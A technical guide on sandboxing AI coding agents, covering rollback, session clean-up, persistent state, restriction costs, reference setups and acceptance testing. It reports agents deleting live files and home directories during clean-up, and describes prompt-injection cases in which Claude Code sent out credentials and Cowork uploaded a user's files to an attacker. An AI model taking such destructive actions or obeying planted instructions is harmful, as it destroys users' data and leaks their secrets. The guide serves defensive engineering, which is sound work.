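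Even a correct commit can stop halfway. If a task includes a bank transfer and an email, Atomix has to release one before the other. If the transfer succeeds but the email keeps failing, Atomix can only report what happened. The prototype runs in a single process and doesn't guarantee that every action happens exactly once after a crash.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) uses transactions more broadly, defining an agent's transaction as a unit of work whose effects become visible only after validation. If validation fails, the system rolls back the work or compensates for its effects. The paper's prototype, ACID-Agent, divides data analysis into short cycles of exploring, running code and checking the result. When a check fails, it discards the attempt and tries again with feedback about the problem.

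On 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code 64.0% with the same model, but ACID-Agent used more than twice as many coding steps. With a stronger model, the gap shrank to about three points, 77.4% against 74.2%. These scores show that keeping failed attempts out of later work can improve an analysis. The test didn't involve emails or payments, so it provides little evidence about how to handle them.

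### When the agent needs a real reply

Holding an action works only if the agent can continue without its result. If the agent has to open a support ticket and put the ticket's number in a document, a message that the request is queued doesn't help, and the agent may stop or invent a number. In the library upgrade, the test suite posts a trial order and checks the payment company's response. The test would fail if the sandbox held the order, and returning a made-up success message would make it pass without testing the connection.

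The developer has several ways around this:

- **Use a test service.** It returns real replies without affecting customers, as the trial order does. The request still leaves the sandbox, so it mustn't contain secrets.
- **Make the action provisional.** Some services can reserve a payment and collect it later, or save an email as a draft. The agent gets a real reference number, and the final step waits for approval.
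- **Ask for a dry run.** Patil and colleagues point to cloud services that can check a request without carrying it out. This suits an agent that needs to know whether a call would succeed, but not one that needs the identifier of something new.
- **Run it and compensate if necessary.** This is what Atomix does with hotel bookings. The provider sees the booking immediately, and cancelling it may cost money.
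- **Split the task.** The developer approves the work so far, the action runs for real, and its reply starts a new transaction.

Splitting the task is often the only choice for an irreversible action, but the developer then can't undo the first part if a later part fails. Suppose she wants the agent to publish a new version of her app and then email her customers a link to it. She can approve the publication separately, after which the agent receives the real link and prepares the email, which stays in the outbox. If she then finds that the release is broken, she can discard the email, but anyone who has already downloaded the release still has it.

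## Ending the session: what to discard and what to keep

The developer has committed the 17 files she accepted from the HTTP library upgrade and discarded the rest. But the sandbox still holds the rejected Git hook, its database server is still running, and any access token she gave the agent still works. Deleting the sandbox immediately might destroy the only copy of the session's log, and it wouldn't cancel any tokens.

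### The order of work

1. **Stop every process.** A running program can change a file while the developer copies it. Closing the agent's window may not stop its work. OpenAI, which hosts sandboxes for companies that build their own agents, warns that closing the stream of progress messages doesn't cancel the task. If she needs the database's contents, she shuts the server down properly first. Stopping the whole container or virtual machine then ends everything else inside it.
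2. **Export the approved results and the logs.** This has to come before deletion, and also before she revokes the credentials, because pushing a branch needs one that works. She should open the exported copies to check that they are complete. Some services only allow access to files while the sandbox is connected, in which case she ends the agent's work but leaves the machine on until she has finished.
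3. **Revoke the credentials.** Deleting a sandbox deletes its copy of a token, but the service that issued the token will still accept any other copy. Removing it from the product's settings may not help either. In Claude Code's cloud version, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains, each session copies its environment variables at startup and keeps those values. The developer therefore has to cancel the token at the service that issued it. Doing this before deletion means that if the deletion fails, the leftover sandbox can't use the token.
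4. **Destroy the sandbox from outside.** The agent shouldn't delete its own workspace, for reasons that the accidents below make clear.
5. **Check what is left.** She looks for remaining sandboxes, storage volumes and rented machines, and confirms that only the 17 accepted files have changed in her project. After unattended runs, Anthropic advises reviewing every path that the session could write to. Deletion can also fail at first. OpenAI's service may refuse the request while a task is finishing, so the program that sent it has to try again.

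If the developer suspects an attack, she should revoke the credentials first, because an attacker can use a stolen token from another machine even after the sandbox has stopped. She may also want to save a checkpoint that includes process memory before stopping the sandbox, since malicious code may exist only in memory and would otherwise be erased.

In Docker Sandboxes' clone mode, she can lose the agent's work at the fourth step. Removing the sandbox deletes the agent's clone of the repository and, according to Docker's *Architecture*, the Git remote, which is the named connection through which she fetched the agent's work. Git normally deletes its record of a remote's branches along with the remote. If she has fetched the work but not merged it or made a local branch, there may be nothing left pointing to those commits, and Git eventually deletes such commits. Creating a local branch before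 removing the sandbox prevents this.

The command `sbx run --rm` skips the export step. According to Docker's *Usage*, it removes the sandbox as soon as the agent exits, even after a failure, without asking for confirmation. That is convenient for an experiment but risky in clone mode, where you could lose an hour of unfetched work if the agent crashes.

### When clean-up does the damage

In September 2026, a developer had Claude Code carry out 11 repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the developer told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files.

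When the agent deleted the old test copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files in under two minutes. Only about 7,300 of them were supposed to go, and the other 48,218 were live. The deletion also destroyed the part of the Git repository that stores file contents, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files.

A month earlier, Sebastien Guillemot had wanted something very close to an ephemeral sandbox. His agents kept filling `/tmp`, the system's folder for temporary files, with gigabytes of leftovers. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) recounts asking Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp` and delete that part afterwards. The model warned that an agent might stay open for a week and lose files it was still using. It wrote a script to detect running agents, which Guillemot found too complicated, and then began reviewing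 its own design without being asked.

During the review, a safety classifier twice switched the work to another model, the second time to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 found that a link inside `/tmp` could cause a deletion to remove files elsewhere. It wrote a delete script meant to refuse any path outside `/tmp` and tested it on Guillemot's real home directory, which the script deleted.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports instead that the check correctly identified the home directory as dangerous, but that the test's clean-up step then deleted it because both steps used the same variable name. Testing with a made-up directory would have prevented the loss in either version. Guillemot recovered most of his data from GitHub, old worktrees, session logs and other copies. Tom's Hardware suspects that the switch to a weaker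 model contributed, which is possible but hard to judge from one accident.

Both stories depend on the users' own reports, and the Reddit post behind the first has since disappeared. But OpenAI has acknowledged similar accidents. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, Codex was running with full access and no sandbox, and the model tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's path, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Docker notes that the agent that deleted a home directory through a folder named "~" was also cleaning up, because it had created that folder by accident.

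### Deleting a volume instead of paths

A recursive deletion starts at a path and works through everything under it. The files it removes can depend on the value of a variable, how the shell expands a special character and, with some tools, where links lead. The command runs with the agent's permissions, so if the agent can delete the live files as well as the test copy, nothing stops the command from continuing into the live files.

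When a sandbox has its own disk image, a program on the host can delete the image without opening the folders inside. The 614 junctions would then have been small records in the image, deleted along with it. AgentFS's single database file has the same advantage.

This protects only what is outside the image. If the live files had also been mounted in the sandbox with write access, the agent could have deleted them through the junctions before the session ended. They should be mounted read-only or not at all. If the sandbox is stored in an ordinary host folder and the project is still mounted inside it, recursively deleting that folder will enter the mount and delete the real files, so the clean-up program has to unmount everything first.

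Deleting a whole volume is safe only if the volume is disposable. PocketOS lost its production database to this kind of deletion. To avoid deleting the wrong volume, the harness can give each sandbox a unique name, record it at creation and later delete only what is on that record. The credential it uses should work only on disposable volumes, and the agent shouldn't have it.

Linux could have solved Guillemot's problem without a delete script. If the harness starts each agent in its own namespace with a private temporary file system at `/tmp`, the kernel discards that file system once the last process using it has exited. The files remain as long as the agent stays open, even if that is a week. These file systems normally store their files in memory, so agents that write many gigabytes would need a disposable disk image instead.

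### What survives on purpose

Developers keep some things from a session so that the next one starts faster or with better information. But anything they keep can also bring back an error they thought they had discarded.

**Memory notes** can spread an error furthest because other agents treat them as facts. Copilot Memory stores details that agents have worked out about a repository. GitHub (2026) gives the example of a code-review agent that notices how a project names its log files. The coding agent later follows the same pattern in a new service, and the command-line agent uses it to find the right log. If the first agent had misread the pattern, the other two could have repeated its mistake.

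To limit this, Copilot checks a note against the current code before using it. GitHub also deletes notes that go unused for 28 days, although the 28 days may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses a note. Notes can come from pull requests that the developer closed without merging. Suppose she rejects the upgrade because the agent removed the check on payment amounts. A note that payments need no such check could remain after she rejects the code, and only the validation step would stop an agent from acting on it.

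An agent can validate a note about a naming pattern by checking the code, but nothing in the repository would confirm or refute a note that the test database is safe to delete. The developer should read new notes before saving them, as she would a changed script, and record which session each came from. If she later finds that a session went wrong, she can delete all its notes. Mounting the saved notes read-only and letting agents only propose additions keeps a bad session from rewriting good notes.

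**Dependency caches** can carry a bad package from one project to another. In the upgrade, a malicious install script with write access to the shared cache could alter a package that a different project installs next week. Lock files usually contain a hash of each package, so the package manager can detect later changes, but not a package that was already malicious when the developer locked it. It is safer to have a separate trusted job fill the cache, and to mount the cache read-only in each session with a private layer for new downloads. If she suspects the cache, she should delete it and download everything again from the registry.

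**Reused containers** are easy to mistake for new ones. With Docker Sandboxes, running the same command in the same project reconnects to the existing sandbox, so a developer who thinks she is starting over may still have last week's packages, settings and agent history. To start over, she has to remove the sandbox and create another. Even then, some storage volumes survive, and downloaded images stay until she runs `sbx reset`. Docker also keeps one store of skills (reusable instructions for agents) on the host for all sandboxes to share. It mounts the store read-only by default, so one session can't change the instructions that others receive.

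**Prebuilt images** preserve whatever was on the disk when someone saved them. Docker warns that a template saved from a sandbox includes any secrets in its files, which anyone who receives the template will also get. A changed compiler or shell script could also return through a template, but a bad setting in the agent's own user-level settings won't, because Docker recreates those whenever it creates a sandbox. Building images from a written recipe with fixed versions is safer than saving a sandbox in which an agent has been working.

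Codex and Claude Code's cloud version both save an image after the set-up script has run. Anthropic states that packages the agent installs during a session don't carry over to other sessions. However, an error in the set-up does carry over. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, for Business and Enterprise customers, everyone with access to the environment shares the saved state, so a bad package could affect a whole team until the state expires or someone resets it.

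**Conversation logs** can mislead an agent that resumes from them. When a developer reopens an idle cloud session, Anthropic provides a new virtual machine and restores the conversation, which may still show the database server as running when it has stopped. Claude Code therefore tells the model which commands ended, much as a harness has to tell it about a rollback. A log can also contain instructions planted by an attacker, so an agent that later reads it to investigate the incident should have no credentials and no network access beyond its connection to the model.

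### How long to keep the logs

A developer may need the session log weeks later, when someone finds a fault in code the agent wrote. Anthropic links each commit that Claude makes in the cloud to its session, and GitHub lets users trace Copilot's commits to logs of its reasoning and tool use. These links are useless once the log is gone. In Claude Code, archiving a session only hides it from the list, while deleting it removes its data permanently.

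Moving a session may not preserve its whole log. If Claude Code has compacted a long cloud session and the developer continues it in her terminal, the terminal receives the summary but not the earlier messages it replaced. Those messages remain only in the cloud session, so deleting that session would lose them.

Logs should be kept at least as long as anything else from the session. If a memory note or an image from the session is still in use after six months, the log may be the only way to find out where an error in it came from. Keeping full transcripts that long is risky because they contain secrets. The developer could remove secrets before export, delete the full transcript after a month or two, and keep a shorter record of the commands, changed files, approvals and names of the credentials used. The harness should copy the log out of the sandbox while the agent works, since a crash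 may leave nothing to export.

### How long the environments last

| Environment | Life of the working copy | What later sessions can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | A container for each task | The state after set-up, for up to 12 hours |
| Claude Code on the web | A fresh virtual machine for each session, which Anthropic reclaims after a period of inactivity | The disk after set-up, for about seven days |
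| Copilot cloud agent | An ephemeral environment, with a limit of about an hour on GitHub Actions | GitHub's prebuilt image, and memory notes if enabled |
| Docker Sandboxes on the user's machine | Until the user removes it | The whole sandbox |
| OpenAI-hosted sandbox | Can disappear after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals | Saved configuration |

Copilot's session time limit seems to be changing. In mid-2026, GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* listed a hard limit of 59 minutes for every session. GitHub's newer troubleshooting guide says the agent can also work in a separate cloud sandbox, and mentions the one-hour timeout only for sessions on GitHub Actions.

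Whether a sandbox keeps its files depends on the service. *Persistence*, from the sandbox rental company Daytona, describes the company's sandboxes as persistent unless the user marks one as ephemeral or sets a time for its deletion. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes can expire, but when the agent finishes a turn, the service saves unchangeable copies of the files in one output folder. These copies remain available after the sandbox expires, although OpenAI advises saving them before deleting the session.

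### What a fresh start costs

The most visible drawback of discarding a session is the time needed to set up the next one. In the forum thread *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a user describes a project whose set-up often took 13 minutes or longer, so that changing a few lines of code took 15 minutes. Prebuilt images reduce set-up time. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent starts 20% faster with Actions custom images* (2026) attributes the speedup to a prebuilt environment, but the 20% covers only the agent's own start-up, not the time to install a project's dependencies.

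Reusing the result of set-up for longer saves more time but exposes more sessions to any error in it, so most teams are better off rebuilding daily than weekly. Suppose a team starts 10 sessions a day and set-up takes four minutes. Reusing the saved disk for seven days replaces 70 set-ups with one, which saves about 4.6 hours. But if that set-up installed a malicious package, all 70 sessions would contain it. A daily rebuild would still save 4.2 hours over the week and would limit the package to about 10 sessions, unless the rebuild installed it again.

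Starting fresh also discards what the agent learned. In the upgrade, the next agent would have to rediscover that the tests need a running database. The developer can preserve that fact with one reviewed line in the notes file instead of keeping the whole sandbox.

Unfinished work is harder to replace. In *Cloud Agent Environment Disappears Several Hours into running*, a Cursor user reports that a cloud agent's virtual machine vanished during a long run, for the second time, and its files were lost. Users can also lose work because of a rule they didn't know about. In Claude Code's cloud version, a session waiting for approval of a call to an outside tool counts as inactive, so it can expire while the developer is at lunch. Anthropic restores the conversation but not the commands that were running, and it doesn't guarantee that unpushed files will be kept. An agent on a long task should periodically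 push its work to a separate branch, even before the work is ready for review.

If the upgrade fails for no obvious reason, the staged files and the database's state may explain it better than the log does, and automatic deletion removes both. The developer can delete sandboxes from successful sessions at once and keep failed ones, stopped and without working credentials, for a fixed period. In Docker, `sbx prune --filter until=168h` removes only sandboxes that stopped more than a week ago. Running it with `--dry-run` first shows which ones it would remove.

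## Choosing a setup and testing it

Choosing a setup involves trade-offs between isolation, usefulness and recovery. Cutting off network access protects a developer's keys, but it also stops the package manager from downloading libraries she needs. Deleting the sandbox after every session keeps a poisoned package out of the next one, but it also removes database state that might explain a failed test. Checkpoints and logs make recovery easier, but they preserve any secret the agent has read.

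### What restrictions cost in finished work

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, under three sets of rules. In the open setting, the agent had administrator (root) rights, an unrestricted network and a writable disk. The no-root setting removed only the root rights. The strict setting also limited the network to 205 developer sites and the model provider, and made the disk read-only outside the workspace, temporary folders and some caches.

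All 12 agents finished fewer tasks in the strict setting than in the open one. The loss ranged from 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had both the smallest loss and the largest rise in cost. Seven tasks need something that the strict rules forbid. On the other 82, the runs ended like this:

| Outcome | Open | No root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
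| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the loss came from removing root. The network and file limits, together with tighter privilege restrictions, lowered the score by only another 1.8 points. An agent on a laptop doesn't normally have root, so a developer who sandboxes one would probably see a smaller loss than the headline figures show. These results come from one benchmark, which measures how much the restrictions reduce performance, not how much harm they prevent.

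Agents rarely gave up when something blocked them. In two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues examined closely, almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as compiling a set of tools from source. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that agents at Cursor kept retrying the same blocked command. After Cursor changed the harness to tell the agent which limit had caused the failure, agents recovered much better, though Haugland gives no figures. The agents in Davidovich and colleagues' tests saw only ordinary error messages, so clearer ones might have prevented some of their failures.

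Before running an agent, a team can estimate how much the sandbox will lower its success rate by running the project's normal build and tests inside it. If they pass, an agent will probably manage there too. On the 50 tasks whose official solution still worked under the strict rules, success fell by only 2 points, compared with 15.8 points on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution.

Stricter rules don't always block more harmless tasks. *Ajar* (2026) measures how much unnecessary access various agent defences leave open. Two defences that scored almost equally differed by 37 points in how many harmless tasks they stopped the agent from completing. The choice of permissions to remove therefore matters as much as the number removed. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to find the permissions a task doesn't need. It runs the task with every permission that the project's rules request, then again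 with one removed. If the task still succeeds, that permission was probably unnecessary, though a single success isn't conclusive because the agent may take a different route next time.

### Three setups

| | Agent on a laptop | Unattended agent in the cloud | Agent that needs production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Process rules around the whole harness | A virtual machine for each task | A virtual machine that can reach only a database copy and the model |
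| Staging | A file-system clone of the project | A private Git clone | A script that the agent tests on a copy |
| Checkpoints | Further clones during the session | Regular pushes to a separate branch | Old values of every changed row, plus a backup |
| Approval | Final review of all changed files | Pull request | Before the script runs on the live database |
| Credentials | The model login | A proxy holds the real Git token | A read-only login that expires with the session |
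| Lifetime | Until the developer has committed or discarded the changes | One task, or a few days if it failed | One session, with the log kept |

### A coding agent on a laptop

The developer who is upgrading her HTTP library works next to the agent on her own code, so her main risk is honest mistakes. Process rules are enough for those if they cover the whole harness, not only its shell commands. They also help before the agent acts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three vulnerabilities, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, that let a repository run code before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, Claude Code ran a hook from the repository's settings file at startup. Anthropic has fixed these vulnerabilities, but a sandbox that starts before the harness would also have limited the damage.

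She gives the agent a file-system clone of the project and hides the original. Unlike a Git worktree, the clone includes her uncommitted edits. A script outside the sandbox clones the working copy every few minutes. These checkpoints include changes made through the shell, and the agent can't delete them.

Some tools have to write outside the project, for example to a package cache. NVIDIA recommends that the operating system block such writes unless the user approves them, and that it block writes to shell configuration and other sensitive paths even with approval. The sandbox program also needs protection, so Anthropic advises installing the runtime outside every folder the session can write to.

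Anthropic's Cowork can mount a folder so that the agent can read and write files but not delete them. A folder of documents mounted this way still needs a backup, because an agent with write access can erase a file's contents.

The only credential in the sandbox is the login for the model. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among other steps, it told Claude to read the user's Amazon credentials and send them to an outside server, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks whether the agent is doing what the user asked had no mismatch to flag, because the instructions came from the user. The prompt fails if the sandbox hides the credentials, because Claude can't read them.

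The developer gives up some convenience. She can't watch the edits appear in her usual project window, and she has to list the package registry and the payment company's test service before the session starts. Returning to a checkpoint won't restore a running database. If a malicious package attacks the kernel, process rules also protect her less than a virtual machine would.

### An unattended coding agent in the cloud

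When an agent runs unattended, nobody can answer a permission prompt, so the sandbox has to enforce its limits without one. Each task gets its own virtual machine and a private clone of the repository, and the agent can export its work only as a branch for a pull request. A person has to approve any change to build or CI files.

On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start as root when the user has switched off permission prompts, so the team has to install compilers and system packages in the image beforehand. This probably saves more tasks than loosening the network rules would, because much of the loss in Davidovich and colleagues' tests came from removing root. The agent also needs a longer time limit than it would without restrictions, because many of the extra failures in those tests were timeouts.

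The list of allowed sites should be short, but even an allowed site can let data out. An outside researcher showed Anthropic a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic API key. When Claude Cowork found the file in the user's folder, it read other files there and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs in order to work. Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. A team could similarly allow downloads from a package registry but block uploads to it.

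Pushing to a branch every so often protects the code but not the installed packages. The guide *Sandboxing* describes Sprites, cloud machines from Fly.io that persist between tasks and can return to a checkpoint of the whole system. According to the guide, the choice between a temporary and a persistent sandbox depends on security, cost and continuity. For unattended work, a new machine for each task is the safer default, because nobody is checking what the last task left behind. A persistent machine is reasonable for a task that runs for days.

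The team gives up the chance to correct the agent early. If the request was ambiguous, the agent may spend an hour on the wrong interpretation, and the reviewer won't find out until the pull request. The agent also can't test against services outside the allowed list.

### An agent that needs production data

Suppose a company has charged some customers twice, and an agent has to find the cause and correct the records. The agent gets a read-only login to a recent copy of the database, with names and card details masked. Anthropic observes that a company can use an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to production. Using a copy also keeps slow queries from delaying customers.

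To correct the records, the agent tests a script on a second, writable copy. The developer reviews the script, the number of rows it changed, and a sample of those rows before and after the change. If she approves, a separate job with its own write access runs exactly that script on the live database in one transaction. The job cancels the transaction if the number of changed rows differs from the number she saw.

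The script also saves the old value of each row it changes. If the company discovers a day later that the correction was wrong, it can restore only those rows and keep the orders that have arrived since. Restoring a full backup would erase those orders.

Cowork's credential handling suits this setup. It keeps the user's main credentials in the computer's own password store and gives the virtual machine a limited, single-session token, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

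This arrangement is slow in an emergency, and masking may hide the fault. If the double charges affect only customers whose names contain an accented letter, the agent won't find the pattern in masked names. Someone with access then has to run the query on the real data and give the agent only the result.

### When protection pays

A rough rule compares the time a sandbox saves with the time it adds. Protection pays when

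p × H × s > a

Here p is the chance of a damaging error in a session, H is the number of hours lost to such an error, s is the share of that loss the sandbox prevents, and a is the number of hours the sandbox adds to each session. With invented values of p = 1/500, H = 20 and s = 90%, the left side is 0.036 hours, or about 2.2 minutes per session.

The answer depends heavily on p, which nobody knows well. The public session logs discussed earlier contained about one hard-to-reverse episode per 1,900 sessions. At that rate, the same 20-hour loss justifies spending only 34 seconds per session. The logs also had a damaging episode about every 15 sessions. If each one wastes 15 minutes and checkpoints save half of that, these smaller errors justify another 30 seconds.

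Computing usually accounts for little of the time a sandbox adds. *Airlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that lengthened tasks from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds on average. Failed tasks can add far more time. Suppose each failure takes half an hour of the developer's time. If the sandbox makes an extra 1.8% of sessions fail, roughly as the network and file limits did in Davidovich and colleagues' tests, it adds about 32 seconds per session. With the full loss of 7.4 points, it adds 2.2 minutes, which cancels the entire benefit in the invented example.

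A sandbox can also save time by reducing interruptions. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. If a sandbox removes ten prompts that would each have taken 15 seconds, it saves 2.5 minutes, which may justify using it even if it never prevents a loss.

Averages work less well for rare, very large losses. A 1 in 500 chance of losing 20 hours and a 1 in 500,000 chance of losing 20,000 hours have the same average, 2.4 minutes per session. But losing 20 hours makes for a bad week, and losing 20,000 hours, about ten years of one person's work, could close a small company. A team that runs 5,000 sessions a year would expect the larger loss once in a century, so its records would probably show no sign of the danger until the loss happened.

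If the chance of losing more than x hours falls no faster than 1/x as x grows, the average loss is infinite. Real losses have a limit, since a company can lose only what it has, but the estimated average then depends mostly on where someone sets that limit. The developer should first list the losses she couldn't accept and prevent those regardless of the rule, for example by keeping a backup that the agent's credentials can't reach. She can use the average to decide about the rest.

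### An acceptance test

The test needs a disposable virtual machine filled with fake data, because a test on real files can destroy them, as Guillemot's did. The virtual machine should otherwise match the real setup closely. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent's process sandbox may silently fall back to weaker protection in a container that lacks the features the sandbox needs.

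1. **Plant marker files.** Each contains a unique random text. Some go inside the project, including one that Git ignores. Others go in the home directory, in the package cache and in a folder to which a link in the project leads. One should look like an SSH key.
2. **Hash the base files.** A program outside the sandbox records the contents, path, permissions and link target of every file.
3. **Run the normal build and tests in the sandbox.** A sandbox that blocks everything would pass most of the other steps.
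4. **Write and delete by every route.** Use the built-in editor, the shell, a Python script, a hook, a tool server and a helper agent. With each, try to overwrite, rename and delete markers through a relative path, an absolute path, a symbolic link and a hard link. That makes 72 attempts. Try to read the fake key as well, then compare the hashes.
5. **Interrupt a commit.** Kill the commit program at random moments and restart it. Once it has recovered, the base files should be either all old or all new.
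6. **Discard a session.** Do this with changes staged and a server running. Then look for processes, storage volumes and tokens that still work, and search the host for text that the agent wrote.
7. **Restore from a backup.** Delete the base files, restore them on a clean machine and time how long it takes until the project's tests pass.
8. **Repeat the fourth step without the sandbox.** The markers should now change. If they don't, the test never attempted what it was supposed to.

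In the fourth step, a program should make the attempts directly where possible, because a model may refuse to delete a file, and its refusal doesn't show whether the sandbox would have blocked the deletion.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) shows why the last step matters. The researchers ran dangerous commands with a sandbox on and off, and got 88 valid pairs of runs. In 45 pairs, the command ran only when the sandbox was off. In the other 43, the sandbox made no difference. The researchers had to fix four faults in how their test delivered the commands before they could trust these results.

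| What to record | How to measure it | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that got out | Base files that changed without a commit | Comparing contents but not permissions |
| Leftovers | Everything that remains after a discard | Checking only files that Git tracks |
| Recovery time | From the error until work can continue | Stopping the clock when the restore command ends |
| Prompts per task | Each time a person has to act | Leaving out the final review |
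| Task success | The same ordinary tasks with and without the sandbox | Running too few tasks |

A fast rollback can be incomplete. In Chen and colleagues' test, a failed step, a rollback and a check together took about 100 ms with Git's restore command and 179 ms with Cordon. But Git left a median of 73 differences behind, and the agent couldn't continue its work in any of the 15 trials.

Measuring task success takes many runs because an agent's results vary so much from run to run. With 100 runs in each condition and a success rate near 70%, a difference of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. Running the same tasks in both conditions and comparing the results task by task helps somewhat. A small team may learn more from examining why individual tasks failed.

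### What a clean result proves

If a sandbox fails in a share p of trials, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is

p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula, 3/n, to surgeons who report operations without complications. It gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate after n trials without a failure, and works when n is above 30. After 60 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.2% takes 1,500.

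The trials must also be independent. If a rule blocks a certain deletion once, it will almost certainly block the same deletion 59 more times, so the repeats add hardly any evidence. Killing a commit 60 times is more informative because each attempt stops it at a different moment. Cordon had no failures in 45 workflows, which would give an upper limit of 6.7% on its failure rate. But those workflows repeat five kinds of risk, so they count as fewer than 45 independent trials.

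The limit applies only to errors like those in the test. Seventy-two error-free attempts on local files provide no evidence about a call that deletes a cloud database. When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the study looked for them, how many patients it followed, and for how long. For a sandbox, the first question is whether the test would have detected a changed permission or a file in an unexpected folder. Another is whether the test ran long enough, because a ten-minute test won't reveal a staging area that fills the disk after a week.

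A clean test helps estimate s in the break-even rule, the share of the loss that the sandbox prevents, but it doesn't show how often agents make errors, which is p. The upper limit from the 3/n rule is a poor estimate of p. Suppose a developer has run 60 sessions without a sandbox and lost nothing. The rule puts the upper limit at 5%, which, with a 20-hour loss and 90% protection, would justify spending 54 minutes per session on safety. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits to be cautious can backfire in decisions like this one. They recommend combining the clean record with whatever else is known and keeping the full range of uncertainty. The rates from session logs would be a better starting point here.

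A result also applies only to the version and settings that the developer tested, so she should repeat the full test after updating the harness, the operating system or the sandbox's rules. Davidovich and colleagues used a shorter check before every run, trying operations that the sandbox should block, some ways around the blocks, and operations that it should allow. If a required check failed, they discarded that sandbox and started a new one before the agent did any work.
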